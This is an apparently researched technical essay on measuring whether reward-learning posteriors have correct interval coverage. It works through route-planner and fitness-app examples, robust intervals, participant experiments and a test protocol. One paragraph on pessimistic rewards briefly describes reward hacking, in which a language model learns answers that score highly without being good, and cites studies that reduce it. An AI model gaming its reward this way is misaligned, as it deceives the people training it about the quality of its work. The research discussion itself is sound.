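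Wu and Martin then dropped the logistic curve. They defined the threshold as the cut-off that misclassifies the fewest patients, and built a posterior from that misclassification rate. With Syring and Martin's exponent, the intervals reached 95% coverage. This worked because the threshold is, by definition, a property of the patients' measurements and answers. The analyst can't define the fitness user's true weight in the same way, because it isn't a property of the choices.

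The next table compares the 90% intervals for the user with moods and the user who undervalues fitness:

| Method | Coverage with moods | Coverage with undervalued fitness, 1,000 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posterior | 59% | 0.2% |
| Sandwich-adjusted | 90% | 0.2% |
| Bagged | 93% | 2% |
| Tempered, α = 0.25 | 90% | 12% |
| Tempered, α = 0.082 | 99.6% | 90% |

The sandwich adjustment gets the first column right using only the data, but an analyst could choose the exponent in the last row only if they already knew that the estimate was 0.3 too low.

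### Modelling the bias

A richer choice model can move the centre of the interval. The analyst adds parameters that describe the mismatch between the model and reality, and infers them together with the others. Kelly and colleagues list this among the main strategies for handling such a mismatch.

This works well if the bias leaves a trace in the data. For the user with a true weight of 1 who picks at random one time in five, the estimated weight depended on the questions. Adding a rate of random answers, r, to the model gives

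P(healthier route) = (1 − r) / (1 + exp(−wd)) + r/2

where w is the weight on fitness and d is the difference in fitness between the routes. If half the questions have d = 1 and half have d = 3, the data determine both w and r, and the interval centres on the true weight. After 1,000 choices it extends about 0.36 either side, compared with 0.16 if the analyst knew r in advance. Learning about the bias therefore takes about five times as many choices for the same precision. If every question had d = 1, the data couldn't distinguish a weight of 1 with some random answers from a weight of 0.78 with none.

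The user who undervalues fitness leaves no such trace. Suppose the analyst has a flat prior on the weight and assumes that people count fitness at somewhere between half and all of its true weight, with every fraction equally likely. With unlimited choices, the 90% interval runs from 0.72 to 1.35, and its centre moves from 0.7 to a median of 0.99, almost exactly the true weight. But a user with a true weight of 0.7 who counts fitness in full would make the same choices and get the same interval, which just misses 0.7. The identified set, from 0.7 to 1.4, contains the true weight for both users.

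In *Robust Simulation Based Inference*, Tomaselli, Ventura and Wasserman (2025) develop a general way to enrich models that are easy to simulate but whose likelihood is hard to calculate. They use exponential tilting, which multiplies the model's probabilities by the exponential of some extra terms, then rescales them to add up to one. The route planner's position bias is a tilt of the Boltzmann rule, since it multiplies the first option's share by exp(b). That example shows that a tilt can describe a bias correctly even when the size of the bias can't be inferred.

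Their other approach keeps the original model and estimates the parameter that brings it closest to reality, called the projection parameter. They avoid the Kullback–Leibler divergence, because it can make estimates sensitive to small departures from the model. One of their alternatives is the Hellinger discrepancy, which for a finite set of choices is

Σ_x (√P_θ(x) − √P₀(x))²

where P_θ is the model and P₀ the true distribution. Their confidence sets are valid for the projection parameter even if the model is wrong. For the fitness user, though, the model matches the choices exactly at 0.7, so the projection parameter is 0.7 under any sensible discrepancy.

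In *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025) add an error term to the simulator's output and fit it to many real observations whose true parameters are unknown, so that simulated data resemble real data. On their test problems, this gave better-calibrated posteriors than earlier methods. But they warn that the best fit "does not guarantee posterior coverage", and that matching simulated data to real data doesn't by itself determine how to correct the posterior. They have to assume that the corruption doesn't change what the parameters mean. Both versions of their error term are also centred on zero, so they describe extra noise rather than a consistent bias in one direction.

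### Pessimistic rewards for language models

In reward learning for language models, the most common robust methods don't report a wider interval. They lower the reward of an answer when its value is uncertain. Hahami and colleagues derive a general formula for this from a posterior p over an answer's reward r:

pessimistic reward = −τ log E_p[exp(−r/τ)]

This equals the lowest value, over all distributions Q, of the expected reward under Q plus τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from p. The formula therefore covers a set of distributions, like the methods with many priors, but it penalizes those far from the posterior. A large τ gives the ordinary average, while a τ near zero gives the lowest reward possible under the posterior. For a normal posterior with mean μ and variance σ², the result is μ − σ²/(2τ).

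Developers often approximate the posterior by training several reward models. Suppose eight models give an answer a reward of 2 and two give it −2. The average is 1.2, the minimum is −2, and the formula with τ = 1 gives −0.46. At τ = 0.3, the formula gives −1.5, but the normal shortcut gives −3.5, which is lower than the reward from any of the ten models. Hahami and colleagues warn about this excess pessimism at small τ.

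They also summarise two experimental studies. Coste and colleagues found that pessimistic rules reduced reward hacking, in which a language model learns to produce answers that score highly without being good. Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions but noted that the reward models in a group can share faults. Taking the minimum could do worse than taking the average if the group was too small or its models too similar.

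Shared faults are likely when every reward model relies on the same choice model. Ten models trained on the fitness user's choices would all learn a weight near 0.7, and their agreement would make the penalty small. In the route-planner example, the single-prior posterior has a mean of 0.58 and a variance of 0.038. With τ = 1, the pessimistic value of the quiet street is 0.56, but its true value is 0. The studies by Coste and by Eisenstein support pessimism as a way to get better answers, but don't show that its intervals have the right coverage.

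### Are robust intervals too wide to act on?

One objection is that robust intervals are often too wide to be useful. The interval from −0.32 to 1.48 includes zero, so we can't tell from it whether the user prefers the quiet street. A system that asked for more choices whenever its interval included zero would never stop asking this user. Miller and Dunson concede that coarsened posteriors are sometimes "less concentrated than one would like", especially if the model turns out to be better than expected.

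One reply is that the data never justified the narrower interval. According to *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026), robust methods have shown that much of the apparent information in some economic analyses came from the part of the prior that the data couldn't revise. The analyst can also use the width to decide what kind of data to collect. After 1,000 choices, the robust interval in the route-planner example is 1.42 wide, and 1.2 of that comes from the unknown bias. Thousands more choices from the same list would barely narrow the interval, so it would help more to change the order of the list.

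A system can also make decisions without knowing the sign of a preference. A Γ-minimax decision has the smallest expected loss under the worst prior in a set Γ. When Γ contains every prior that the data can't revise, *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) notes that the calculation is simple because it only requires finding the worst loss within the identified set for each posterior draw, then averaging over the draws.

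Suppose unlimited choices show that s = 0.2, so v is between −0.4 and 0.8. The loss is how much worse the recommended street is than the better one. It is at most 0.4 if the system recommends the quiet street and at most 0.8 if it recommends the fast one, so the quiet street is the robust choice. If asking the user directly would reveal which street is better, the system should ask when the question burdens the user by less than 0.4. With the original single prior, the expected loss from recommending the quiet street is only 0.02, so the system would hardly ever ask.

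If s is above 0.6 or below −0.6, every value in the identified set has the same sign, so the system doesn't need to ask the user. This is true of 55% of users when values follow the assumed prior and there is actually no bias. The figure drops to 5% if the analyst allows for biases of up to 2 in either direction, and the objection is then largely correct. Narrower limits on the bias make the intervals more useful but more likely to exclude the truth.

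## Which tests would tell us about real people?

The most direct test is to give participants a reward, infer it from their choices, and count how often the posterior interval contains it. This measures coverage with real people, but only for rewards that an experimenter has assigned. Nobody knows a person's own true reward, so evidence about people's own values has to be indirect: how well the model predicts their choices, and how what they choose compares with what they say. Simulations are still an easy way to find out which errors would matter most. The software should pass SBC before any of these tests, or the analyst could mistake a bug for a fact about people.

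### Simulated people with unusual rewards

The analyst chooses a set of true rewards, simulates many data sets for each one using the model's own choice model, and reports fixed-truth coverage for each reward. Reporting the direction of the misses also helps, because if the intervals always miss on the side nearer the prior mean, the prior has probably pulled them there. The analyst can also compute coverage for shifted populations, such as one with twice the assumed spread, by reweighting the same results.

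The choice of truths limits what the test can find. Liu and colleagues, whose model of chatbot comparisons lets β vary between people, checked coverage with 2,000 simulated data sets, enough to measure it to within about half a percentage point. But every data set used the same true parameters, so coverage could be different for other values. In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used 10 simulated users with different rewards to test a robot that designs its own comparison questions. They drew 1,000 random sets of reward weights, grouped them into 10 clusters and gave each user the weights at the centre of one cluster. Each centre is an average, and averaging leaves out the extremes. To test coverage, an analyst should add some extremes by hand, such as a user who cares about only one feature or one who likes what most people avoid.

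With 1,000 data sets per reward, the standard error of the estimated coverage is about one percentage point when true coverage is 90%. If the analyst tries 20 rewards and true coverage is 90% for all of them, the lowest estimate will typically be about 88% by chance. The analyst should therefore repeat the worst case with new random numbers before drawing conclusions from it.

Low coverage for some rewards means users with those rewards would get unreliable intervals even if they chose exactly as the model assumes. Good coverage for every reward does not show whether real people choose that way.

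### Crossing the choice models

In a crossed simulation, one choice model generates the data and another does the inference. Take the fitness app again, with a true weight of 1 and 400 choices between routes that differ by one unit of fitness. The simulated users follow the Boltzmann rule exactly, or pick at random one time in five, or count fitness at only 0.7 of its true weight. The analyst assumes one of these three models, with the right error rate or discount built in, or gives all three equal prior probability. With a flat prior on the weight and the normal approximation, coverage of the 90% interval is:

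| Model assumed in the analysis | Users follow the Boltzmann rule | Users pick at random one time in five | Users count fitness at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rule | 90% | 33% | 12% |
| Random one time in five | 40% | 90% | 81% |
| Fitness counted at 0.7 | 15% | 82% | 90% |
| All three, equally probable | 81% | 97% | 89% |

Coverage is 90% wherever the two models match, which is the only case a prior-drawn test includes. Each kind of error lowers the share of healthier choices by a similar amount, from 73% to 67% or 68%, so an analyst who allows for the wrong kind still gets coverage above 80%. The plain Boltzmann rule has the lowest coverage in the table.

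Giving all three models equal probability keeps coverage above 80% in every column, but it makes the interval about twice as wide as necessary when users follow the Boltzmann rule. The choices alone are not enough to determine which row to use, because every question has the same difference in fitness and all the models can fit any percentage of healthier choices.

In the crossed simulations described earlier, Bajgar and colleagues used different values of β, and Hong and colleagues simulated people with several biases. They measured how well the learner predicted actions or how far its estimate was from the truth. Reporting a full table of coverage is a proposal based on their work, not an established practice.

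A low figure in the table shows that an error would do damage if people made it, but not that people make it. If every figure were high, that would reassure us only about the errors the analyst thought to include.

### Participants with assigned rewards

Experimental economists can control what participants value using a method called induced value, which Vernon Smith set out in 1976. If an experimenter promises to buy a token from a participant for £5, the token is worth £5 to that participant, whatever they think of the token itself. For this to work, participants must prefer more money to less, their pay must depend on their choices, and the pay must outweigh other motives such as boredom or a wish to please the experimenter.

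In the street example, the experimenter could give each participant a private scoring rule that awards θ points for taking a quiet street and deducts one point for every extra minute of walking. Participants would then choose between routes and receive a bonus proportional to their points. The software would compute a 90% interval for θ from the choices alone, and the experimenter would report the share of participants whose interval contains their assigned θ.

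If the experimenter draws the assigned rewards from the model's prior, the prior can't cause low coverage. Either the choice model is wrong, or some participants misunderstood or ignored their tariff. A short quiz beforehand can help rule out the second explanation. High coverage supports the choice model for this task but gives no evidence about the prior, because the experimenter chose the rewards.

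Several recent studies have run similar tests but did not measure coverage. Tung and colleagues asked 25 people to choose between pairs of robot paths, six pairs for each task. They were told to keep the robot from passing over electronics on a table, or to keep a delivery robot off asphalt roads. The median correlation between the inferred and assigned rewards was 0.97 for the table task and 0.78 for the road task. The better of two rival methods scored 0.75 and 0.57.

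A correlation doesn't depend on the width of the posterior, and it stays the same if every inferred reward doubles, so the 0.97 is compatible with almost any coverage. Tung and colleagues' system keeps a full posterior over the weights, so they could have counted how often its intervals contained the assigned weights. But the result would have been hard to interpret, because the instructions described the numerical weights only in words. Under the assigned weights, the penalty for crossing a stretch of asphalt, including the penalty for path length, is twice that for the same stretch of grass. Participants were told only that grass might be less energy-efficient, so an interval could miss the assigned weight and still be right about what a participant understood.

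In a larger study, *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2027), 101 participants taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. Each participant saw a picture of the correct arrangement and built pairs of arrangements, one better than the other. They took turns with a simulated second teacher whose lessons they couldn't see. In some rounds, the robot first showed them an example of what it had already learned. The robot's final belief was closest to the assigned reward when the robot chose this example to correct the participant's likely misconceptions, but the effect was small.

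Mirenzi and Admoni reported the average alignment between the robot's belief and the assigned weights, and regret, which is the reward lost by acting on the belief. The robot's belief consisted of 2,000 weighted candidate rewards, so intervals would be easy to calculate. But the simulated teacher gave half the lessons, so the intervals' coverage would partly reflect its choices. Participants also earned $12 an hour however well they taught, so the reward was assigned by instruction alone.

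The picture also leaves part of the reward open. The reward function has nine weights and a fixed overall size, so it has eight free numbers. The picture fixes six of these, two coordinates for each object. The other two set how much a misplaced cup matters compared with a misplaced fork or knife. An experimenter should either tell participants these two numbers or leave them out when measuring coverage.

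In a user study, Trinh and colleagues gave some participants a randomly generated reward function and let others design their own. The researchers knew the true reward in both cases, so they could have checked whether the robot's bound on its loss held for each participant. They reported how many demonstrations the robot needed and how participants rated its plan. They also found that 14% of the demonstrations in a grid environment and 8% in a driving environment were suboptimal, so people make mistakes even when they can see the reward function.

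*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), another study with 8 people, compared policies trained on human ratings with policies trained on simulated ones. The policies trained on simulated ratings did only slightly better. This is encouraging for performance, but a system can perform well even if its posterior is badly calibrated.

Assigned rewards can reveal careless answers, a pull towards the first option in a list, or moods that affect a whole session, but they work less well for the user who undervalues fitness because its benefits are months away. Points that count towards today's bonus involve no delay, so this user might choose perfectly in the laboratory. The experimenter could delay the payment for fitness by six months, but a participant who prefers £9 now to £10 in six months isn't necessarily making a mistake. The experimenter would have to decide how much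 the delayed money ought to be worth, so the assigned reward would no longer be a known truth.

The value of β may not carry over either. People probably choose more carefully when each point is worth more money, so a β that gives good coverage in the laboratory could be too high for someone idly comparing routes on a phone.

### How many participants are enough?

With N participants and one interval each, the standard error of the measured coverage is

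√(c(1 − c) / N)

where c is the true coverage. At 90% coverage and 100 participants this is 3 percentage points. An analyst could decide in advance to call the result a failure if 84 or fewer of the 100 intervals contain the truth, which would happen only 4% of the time with true coverage of 90%. If true coverage were 80%, the test would fail 87% of the time. It would miss smaller shortfalls more often than not, since coverage of 85% would fail only 43% of the time.

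| True coverage | Participants needed to detect the shortfall 80% of the time |
|---|---|
| 80% | about 70 |
| 85% | about 250 |
| 87% | about 670 |

These figures are for a one-sided test at the 5% level. Many robot studies are much smaller. With 12 participants, even if all 12 intervals contained the truth, the data would still be compatible with coverage of 78%. With 25 participants, a similar test would detect coverage of 80% only 38% of the time.

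It is tempting to get more data by computing several intervals for each person. But someone who misreads the instructions may spoil all of them at once. If each person contributes m intervals and any two of them have a correlation of ρ in whether they miss, the variance of the measured coverage is larger than for independent intervals by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose 100 people contribute five intervals each and ρ is 0.5. The factor is 3, so the 500 intervals carry about as much information as 167 independent ones. The standard error is 2.3 points, compared with 1.3 if the intervals were treated as independent. Even an unlimited number of intervals per person would only reduce the standard error to 2.1. The analyst can avoid guessing ρ by calculating each person's share of successful intervals and computing the standard error from how much that share varies between people.

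Coverage within a small group is harder to measure. If 10 of the 100 participants have unusual rewards, the standard error of that group's coverage is 9.5 points. An experimenter who assigns rewards can reduce this error by giving unusual ones to more participants, but this isn't possible when the test uses people's own values.

### Predicting choices the model hasn't seen

When people choose according to their own values, an analyst can set aside some of each person's choices, compute the posterior from the rest, and use it to predict the ones set aside. The predicted probability of a choice is its probability under the choice model, averaged over the posterior.

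Counting correct predictions is a poor way to score a model. For the user who takes the healthier route 67% of the time, a model that predicts 67% and one that predicts 73% both rate that route as more likely every time, so both are right on 67% of choices. A proper scoring rule distinguishes them because forecasting the true probability gets the best average score. Two common ones are the log score, minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Lower is better for both.

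| Forecast for the healthier route | Average log score | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.250 |
| 67% | 0.635 | 0.222 |
| 73% | 0.645 | 0.226 |

The difference in log score between the last two rows is small compared with the variation from one choice to the next, so it takes about 870 held-out choices for the difference to reach two standard errors.

A posterior predictive check tests for more specific faults. The analyst simulates new choices from the posterior and compares some feature of them with the real data. As Kelly and colleagues explain, such checks assess whether a model can reproduce essential features of the observations, so the result depends on which feature the analyst chooses. For the user whose moods affect whole sessions of 31 answers, the overall share of healthier choices would match the model's predictions, but the session totals would vary four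 times as much as the model predicts. Checking the totals from twenty sessions would reveal this about 99% of the time.

If a model fails these tests, it is wrong about how people choose, or its posterior has concentrated on the wrong reward. It can also pass with the wrong reward, as it does for the fitness user, because an error in the choice model can cancel an error in the reward.

The cancellation sometimes fails when the situation changes, so the analyst should also hold out choices from new situations. In the route-planner example with unlimited choices, an indifferent user has a pull of 0.6 towards the first street listed, and the model attributes nearly all of it to a liking for quiet. The model predicts held-out choices from the same list perfectly. If the planner moves the quiet street to second place, the model predicts that this user will take it 63% of the time, but the true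 figure is 35%.

Conformal prediction uses held-out data to build intervals with a coverage guarantee. Suppose a reward model predicts human ratings of chatbot answers, and the analyst has 99 rated answers that weren't used in training. The analyst calculates the size of the model's error on each, finds the 90th smallest, and extends an interval by that amount on either side of the prediction for a new answer. If the new answer comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so the interval has a 90% chance of containing the new rating. This holds even if the model is wrong, although larger errors make the intervals wider.

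*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* applies a refined version of this to three collections of chatbot answers, setting aside a fifth of the training data for calibration. The intervals are wider for answers where the model's predictions are less certain. The guarantee depends on the new answers being exchangeable with the calibration answers, meaning that their order carries no information. Training breaks this condition when it leads the language model to write answers unlike those in the calibration set. The results include the prediction error on the half of the answers with the narrowest intervals, but not coverage.

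Even perfect conformal coverage would only show that the intervals contain the recorded ratings. The "true" rewards here are a helpfulness score, an overall score and a severity level taken from the data. The overall scores come from UltraFeedback, which was rated by AI models, so intervals can contain them 90% of the time without any human judgement. When people do the rating, the intervals still reproduce their biases. If raters give long answers too much credit, an interval that contains their rating may miss the answer's value to them.

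### Comparing choices with what people say

If a reward posterior describes what someone values, other kinds of evidence about the same values should agree with it. The analyst can infer a reward from the person's choices, ask the person directly how they would trade one thing for another, and ask again after they have lived with the results. Each source needs its own estimate and standard error. If both estimates are right and their errors are independent and normal, then 90% of the time

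|estimate 1 − estimate 2| < 1.645 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

Suppose the fitness user, planning at home, says that one unit of fitness is worth one unit of view, and such statements have a standard error of 0.15. After 1,000 choices, the weight inferred from behaviour is 0.7, with a standard error of 0.067. The difference of 0.3 has a standard error of 0.16, so this test would flag the user only 57% of the time. Averaging over 50 similar users reduces the standard error to 0.023, which makes the disagreement clear. The analyst should therefore report the average difference across people as well as the share of people flagged.

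Disagreement shows that at least one estimate is wrong, but not which one. The user may undervalue fitness when choosing, or may exaggerate its importance when asked. As Armstrong and Mindermann argued, deciding between these explanations requires an assumption about which behaviour better reflects a person's values. Asking again later can help, for example if the user regrets skipping the healthier routes, but the user's preferences could have changed by then.

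Agreement between two estimates is stronger evidence when their sources have different weaknesses. If a habit affects two batches of choices, comparing them can't reveal it, but comparing the choices with a calm statement the person made weeks earlier might. However, someone who wants to seem healthy may exaggerate how much they care about health both in an interview and in front of an experimenter recording their choices. The two estimates would then agree on the wrong weight for health.

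In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) relied on participants' own judgement because the participants' preferences "lack ground truth definitions". Twelve participants taught a robot how its distance from a person should depend on the sharpness of the utensil it was carrying, and how its distance from a stove should depend on the heat. They then inspected models trained on 25, 50 or 100 of their answers and, without knowing which was which, rated how well each captured their preferences. Ratings improved between 25 and 50 answers and then levelled off.

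These ratings show that the models had learned something real, since participants preferred all of them to a model that ignored context. The ratings don't show whether an interval would have been the right width. One possible test would be to show people, in random order, behaviour based on rewards from the middle of their interval, from its ends and from outside it, and ask which they would accept. People might struggle to tell similar rewards apart.

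Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also found that participants' preferences varied a lot. For the sharp utensil, six of the twelve participants wanted roughly the same thing, and the other six described five different variations. This is another reason to report results for individuals as well as the average.

### Corrections that need known truths

Scientists in other fields also have simulators that don't quite match reality. Some correct the resulting posterior using a few real cases for which they know the truth. Ruhlmann, Arbel and colleagues do this for several physical systems in *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2026). One task is to infer the opening angle of a hatch in a wind tunnel from air-pressure readings. The experimenters can set the angle themselves, so they know the true angle.

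The method first trains a neural network on plentiful simulated data to compute posteriors. It then uses the known cases to learn two corrections together. One converts a real observation into the kind the simulator would have produced, and the other moves draws from the network's posterior towards the known truths. Ruhlmann and colleagues tried between 10 and 1,000 known cases. Accuracy improved with more cases, and their method generally did better than earlier ones. A network trained on the known cases alone did badly on some problems even with 1,000 of them, so the imperfect simulator still contributed useful information.

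Ruhlmann and colleagues also note that a simulator can reproduce real data perfectly and still give biased estimates, as the Boltzmann rule does for the fitness user. The analyst needs known truths to detect this bias. Known truths also allow a real-world version of SBC, in which the analyst ranks the known truth of each real case among draws from its posterior. With few cases, this check may detect only large errors. As with ordinary SBC, a posterior that stays close to the prior can also pass it. Ruhlmann and colleagues suspect that this is why one earlier method, RoPE, looked relatively well calibrated with few known cases on one problem.

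Other methods need real observations but not their true parameters. Jang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) warn in *Information-Preserving Domain Transfer with Unlabeled Data in Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference* that making simulated data look like real data can destroy information about the parameter. Their method converts simulated data into realistic data and back again, and penalises the conversion if the network can no longer recover the parameter that produced the data. This improved estimates on most of their test problems, but they still needed real cases with known parameters to show that it worked.

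We rarely know a person's true values, because experimenters can't set how much someone likes quiet streets and then watch that person choose. The nearest substitute is to assign rewards to participants. Using their choices to correct a posterior about people's own values is a proposal, and it assumes that people make the same errors when pursuing assigned rewards as when pursuing their own values.

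The route planner shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose the pull of the first place in the list averages 0.6 and varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.3, while the analyst's prior for it has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. Even with unlimited choices from each person, the 90% interval for the value of a quiet street contains the truth for only 19% of people. The analyst then assigns values to 50 participants, has each answer 200 questions, and measures the pull directly, estimating its average with a standard error of about 0.05. With the corrected prior for the pull, coverage is close to 90%, provided people behave at home as they did in the laboratory. If they pay less attention at home and the average pull there is 0.9, coverage is 75%, which is still much better than 19%, but the analyst can't detect the shortfall from the laboratory data.

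### A worked protocol

Suppose a company wants to know whether it can trust its route planner's 90% intervals for θ, the value of a quiet street over a fast one. The prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, in units of one minute's walking, and β is 1. The company recruits 250 people and writes down all the pass and fail rules before collecting any data.

| Step | Data | What to report | Status |
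|---|---|---|---|
| SBC | 1,000 simulated data sets | Rank histograms | Established |
| Fixed truths | 1,000 data sets for each of nine values of θ | Coverage at each value | Established in statistics |
| Crossed simulation | 1,000 data sets for each pair of choice models | Table of coverage | Proposal |
| Assigned rewards | 250 people, one interval each | Coverage in each group | Established way to set values; measuring coverage is a proposal |
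| Held-out choices | The same 250 people, choosing for themselves | Log score; predicted and actual shares | Established |
| Stated preferences | The same 250 people, asked twice | Average difference from the choices | Proposal, as a test of intervals |

In the crossed simulation, the company includes random answers, moods that affect whole sessions, and a tendency to choose the first street in the list. Among the analysis models with intervals narrow enough to be useful, it picks the one with the highest worst-case coverage.

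For the assigned rewards, 125 participants receive a θ drawn from the prior, and the other 125 either 3 or −3. Each participant makes 60 choices over three days and earns a bonus that depends on their points. The program varies the extra walking time to keep the choices difficult and lists the streets in random order. If each choice provides about a fifth as much information as one reading in the normal example, the 90% interval extends about 0.46 either side of its centre.

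Coverage should be 90% in the first group but only 80% in the second, even if the choice model is perfect, because the prior pulls the second group's estimates towards zero. The company should therefore compare each group's coverage with the simulated coverage for the same rewards. It counts 19 or more misses as a failure in the first group, which would happen about 4% of the time if coverage were 90% and 93% of the time if it were 80%. In the second group, the limit is 34 misses, which would detect coverage of 70% nearly four times in five.

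The participants then make 60 choices about walks they intend to take, this time without earning points. The company computes each person's posterior from 40 choices that list the quiet street first, as its planner normally does. It uses that posterior to predict the other 20 choices, half of which list the quiet street second. Participants also say how long a detour they would accept for a quiet street, once straight away and again two weeks later.

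Suppose the intervals contain the assigned θ in 110 of 125 cases in the first group (88%, with a 95% confidence interval from 81% to 93%) and 98 of 125 in the second (78%). Both results are close to the simulated figures, so the choice model has performed well. The misses in the second group come mainly from the prior, and whether they matter depends on how many real users have preferences as strong as those assigned in that group.

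On their own walks, participants take the quiet street 64% of the time when it comes first, as the model predicted. When it comes second, they take it only 51% of the time, although the model predicted 62%. The standard error is about 2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In the assigned-reward test, random ordering had largely averaged out the tendency to choose the first option, but the planner's fixed order doesn't. The detours participants say they would accept also imply a weaker preference for quiet than the model inferred, and their answers hardly change after two weeks.

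The company could then report that its intervals covered assigned rewards about as often as expected when the streets were in random order. It couldn't claim 90% coverage for users' own preferences, and it would have good reason to think that the planner's fixed order makes the intervals too high. It should next randomise the order in the planner, add the effect of being listed first to the choice model, and repeat the last two steps with new participants.
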